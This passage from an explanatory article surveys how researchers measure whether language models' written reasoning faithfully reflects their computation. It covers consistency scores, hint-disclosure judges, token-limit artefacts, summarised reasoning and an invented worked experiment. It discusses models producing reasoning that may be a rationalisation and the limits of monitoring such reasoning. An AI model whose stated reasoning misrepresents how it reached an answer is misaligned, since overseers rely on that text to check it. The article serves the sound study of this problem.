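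But the experts had only the text to go on, so a judge that looks for the same signs in the same text will tend to agree with them, whether or not those signs reflect what happened inside the model. The most common sign was a skipped step, but a model that does an easy step in a single pass might leave it out of its writing without misrepresenting anything. The experts agreed closely with each other after discussing the difficult cases and discarding those they couldn't settle, but this doesn't show that they were right. Nisbett and Wilson's readers and observers also agreed closely about what made an applicant likeable, and both groups were wrong.

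### A score that followed accuracy

Even without a known truth, researchers can sometimes show that a score measures something else. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) re-examined the simplest score from 2023, how often a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues had treated a high rate as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

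Bentham and colleagues calculated this score for three families of models. Some of the smallest models scored high, apparently because they favoured a particular letter whatever the question was. The researchers therefore shuffled the answer options, asked for another direct answer, and counted how often the model chose the same letter as before. Their corrected score is

*corrected score* = (rate of the same answer with and without reasoning) / (rate of the same letter after shuffling).

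In an invented example, two models each give the same answer with and without reasoning 80% of the time. The correction divides this rate by how often a model picks the same letter after the answer options are shuffled. One model nearly always picks A, so it picks the same letter after 90% of shuffles, and its corrected score is 0.80/0.90 = 0.89. The other always recognises the right option, which, with four options, keeps its letter in only about a quarter of shuffles, so its corrected score is 0.80/0.25 = 3.2. The correction makes the model that recognises the right option look far less faithful than the other, even though their uncorrected scores were the same.

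The results for the real models were similar. Accuracy accounted for 2.5% of the variation in the original score but 74% in the corrected one. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the score may be a poor measure of faithfulness.

That 74% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correction itself creates some of the relationship. The denominator is small only for models that follow an option when it moves, and accurate models do that. The shuffling is still useful because it shows that a model can repeat an answer for causes unrelated to its reasoning. In one of the eight sets of questions, the right answer was always A, so a model that tended to pick A would have looked consistent and accurate.

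### Whether the tests agree with each other

If several tests measured the same property, training a model to do better on one of them should improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a framework they call FaithMATE. They had three small models write several pieces of reasoning for each question, scored these with one test, and trained the models on the highest-scoring ones. In half of the experiments, training also steered the models away from the lowest-scoring ones. The researchers then scored the trained models on all the tests.

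Most of the tests, like the four in the table above, alter the text. One instead alters the model's parameters by unlearning a reasoning step, as Tutek and colleagues did. Training on the unlearning test improved the text-based scores in 47 of 55 comparisons, and training on text-based tests improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48.

The four text-based tests agreed less well with each other. Training on one test improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, when 72 would be expected by chance. Training on added mistakes made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases. These two tests do require opposite responses, since a model does well on added mistakes if its answer changes and on rewording if its answer stays the same.

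These counts give every improvement equal weight, however small. Training on the filler test, for example, raised the unlearning score by only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Several scores could also rise together just because a model had become less sure of its answers, since almost any disturbance would then change them. But when Sun and colleagues combined two trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the early-answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38, while rewording still had very little effect on the model's answers. That model seems to have come to depend more on what its text said, rather than just becoming less sure of its answers.

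Tests of a network's internal activity can also give conflicting results. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They measured how similar the active features were when a model answered directly and when it reasoned first. They also removed the shared features during the direct answer and measured how much less probable that answer became. When the similarity was above the median, the effect of removal was also above the median 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The active features can therefore be similar in both runs even when the shared ones contribute little to the answer.

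The formula used to turn answers into a score seems to matter less. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), three ways of scoring the same change to the reasoning had correlations of at least 0.67. Correlations between different models' average scores across languages and tasks were lower, from 0.10 to 0.52, so a result from one model is a poor guide to another.

Low agreement between tests isn't necessarily a fault, because the tests may measure different properties. Jia and colleagues distinguish three properties of written reasoning. It is sufficient if the answer can be worked out from it, complete if the question adds nothing relevant to it, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. A text can have any of these without the others. Low agreement is a problem only when researchers label the results of different tests "faithfulness".

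### Judges and token limits

A test should also give the same result when only an incidental detail changes. Hint experiments do badly on this because someone has to decide what counts as disclosing a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports an overall disclosure rate for the 12 open-weight models of 74.4% when judged by telltale phrases alone, 82.6% by those phrases plus a panel of models, and 69.7% by Claude Sonnet 4.

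The choice of judge also changed the models' rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the phrases and panel as judge, but seventh with Claude. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

For hints that cited someone's opinion, the panel method and Claude gave the same verdict on 56.5% of responses. That sounds moderate, but the panel method found disclosure 97% of the time and Claude 54%, so they would have agreed on 53.7% even if their verdicts had been unrelated. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then

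(0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06,

where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

In nearly all of these disagreements, the panel method found disclosure and Claude did not (883 responses, against 2 the other way). Claude's stricter definition of disclosure explains this better than careless judging would. With metadata hints, however, Claude alone found disclosure in 297 responses and the panel method alone in 151, so strictness can't explain all the disagreement. Young recommends reporting a range from several judges, which would at least stop people from comparing one study's 39% with another's 75% as if only the models had changed.

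An even more mundane detail nearly reversed a conclusion in July 2026. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the correct answer is to drive, but the model usually recommended walking. Written reasoning seemed to help at first. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model recommended walking in 45% to 95% of responses, depending on the prompt version.

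Jo then read the 35 responses that contained no recommendation and found that 31 had run out of tokens mid-reasoning. The scoring had counted these as not recommending walking, which made reasoning look beneficial. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, no response was cut off, and the rate of recommending walking was 85% to 100%, the same range as without reasoning. If the scoring had treated unfinished responses as wrong, the lower limit would instead have made reasoning look harmful.

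Jo ran into another such problem with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. As a check, Jo gave it activity from the point where the other model was already writing its recommendation to walk. The oracle got 2 of 16 right when asked what answer the model was going to give, but 11 when asked whether the model would say walk or drive. So if the oracle finds nothing, the information may be missing, or the question may be badly worded.

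### When only a summary is available

Most of these tests require reading a model's actual reasoning, and many also require feeding an altered version back to the model. Outside researchers generally can't do either with the strongest commercial models. Anthropic tells developers that the thinking they see is always a summary of the raw reasoning, and many of its models omit even the summary by default. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* also describes showing users only summaries.

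OpenAI cites safety as a reason for withholding raw reasoning, and Anthropic's *extended thinking* guide mentions preventing misuse. OpenAI makes the raw reasoning available for its open-weight gpt-oss models, but *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that OpenAI's hosted models don't offer this.

A summary of a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for the full reasoning in an experiment. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, either the model or the summariser may have left it out. Cutting the summary off after three sentences doesn't stop the model's reasoning at that point, and pasting the summary into a new prompt gives the model a text it didn't write.

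Editing the reasoning is also difficult. *RFEval* (2026) reports that developers' integrity checks on responses, such as digital signatures, interfere with this. The researchers tried supplying altered reasoning over several turns of conversation instead, but the models often treated it as the user's writing. Developers can still run all these tests on their own models, but outsiders mostly have to use open-weight models, and the results may not carry over to others.

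### All three controls on one model

With an open-weight model, an experimenter could apply all three of Hayes's controls to the same questions. All the results in this example are invented. Each question describes a parcel that moves between 20 depots according to a set of rules. The model has to name the depot where the parcel is after eight moves, so guessing would be right 5% of the time, and software can score the answers without a judge.

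The model first answers 1,000 questions with written reasoning, and each answer becomes the target for that question, whether or not it's right. The experimenter then runs the model again under six conditions and counts how often it gives the target. In every condition except the first, the model has to answer immediately.

| Control | Text before the answer | Gives the target |
|---|---|---|
| Aloud or silent | New written reasoning | 88% |
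| Aloud or silent | None | 21% |
| Masking | Filler of the same length | 24% |
| Replay | The original reasoning, reworded and stopped one move early | 87% |
| Replay | Reasoning about a different parcel | 22% |
| Replay | The reworded reasoning with the third move changed and the later moves adjusted to fit | 9% |

Without reasoning, the rate falls by 67 points, and filler recovers only 3 of them. The model therefore needs the content of the reasoning for most of its answers. The reworded version shows that pasting in a text does little harm by itself. When the experimenter changes the third move, 79% of the model's answers match the depot that the altered text implies. The model can't be copying that depot, because the text stops one move early.

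These large differences would be obvious with far fewer questions. Showing that two conditions are equivalent takes many more. The experimenter first has to decide how small a difference would be too small to matter, and then needs roughly

*n* = 8.56 × *d* / *m*²

questions. Here *m* is the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and *d* is the share of questions on which only one of the two conditions gives the target. The 8.56 allows a 5% risk of declaring the conditions equivalent when they really differ by *m*, and gives an 80% chance of success when they don't differ at all.

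If *d* is 0.20 and the margin is 5 percentage points, the experimenter needs about 685 questions. A margin of 2 points would require about 4,300. Using different questions in each condition would require many more, about 1,700 per condition with rates near 50% and a 5-point margin. *CASE* (2026) used 500 questions for a similar set of tests, including filler, early answering and altered reasoning. That sample is large enough to detect a large effect, but too small to establish equivalence within 5 points when *d* is 0.20.

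After the experiment, the conditions count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. Suppose that on 60 questions only the new reasoning gives the target, and on 50 others only the reworded reasoning does. The difference is 1 point, with an interval from −0.7 to 2.7. This lies within the margin, so the conditions count as equivalent.

The comparison between filler and direct answers is less clear. Suppose the model gives the target answer only with filler on 95 questions, and only when answering directly on 65. McNemar's test, which Young used to compare the judges, gives (95 − 65)² / (95 + 65) = 5.6, above the usual threshold of 3.84, so the 3-point gain is unlikely to be chance. The interval for the gain runs from 0.9 to 5.1 points, so the experimenter can't call the two conditions equivalent. This doesn't affect the main conclusion, because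 the model does 64 points better with its own reasoning than with filler.

A difference between reasoning aloud and staying silent doesn't invalidate the experiment for language models, although it does in Hayes's table for people.

| Direct answer compared with reasoning | Filler compared with reasoning | Does the answer follow the altered text? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower | Much lower | Yes | The model needed the content |
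| Much lower | Equivalent | No | The model needed only the extra computation |
| Equivalent | Equivalent | No | The model didn't need the text, which may be a rationalisation |
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Yes | The model uses the text but has another way to reach the answer |
| Much lower | Much lower | No | No firm conclusion, because the model may have noticed the change and repaired it |
| Unclear | Any | Any | No conclusion without more questions |

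The altered text is informative only if the reworded version is equivalent to new reasoning. If rewording alone changes many answers, the changed move may not have affected the result. The experimenter also has to report how many responses ran out of tokens, or the first column could mislead, as Jo's results nearly did.

The third row does not distinguish a rationalisation from an accurate account. Doing so would take a further test, such as adding a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

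The table also describes the average question, so even in the first row some answers may not have needed the text. In the example, the model gave 21% of its target answers directly. To find out whether a particular answer needed the text, the experimenter has to measure how likely the model is to give it without reasoning. Anyone with the model's weights can read off that probability. Without them, the experimenter needs about 300 forced answers to the same question, none of them the target, to show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1%, the threshold Bürger and colleagues used.
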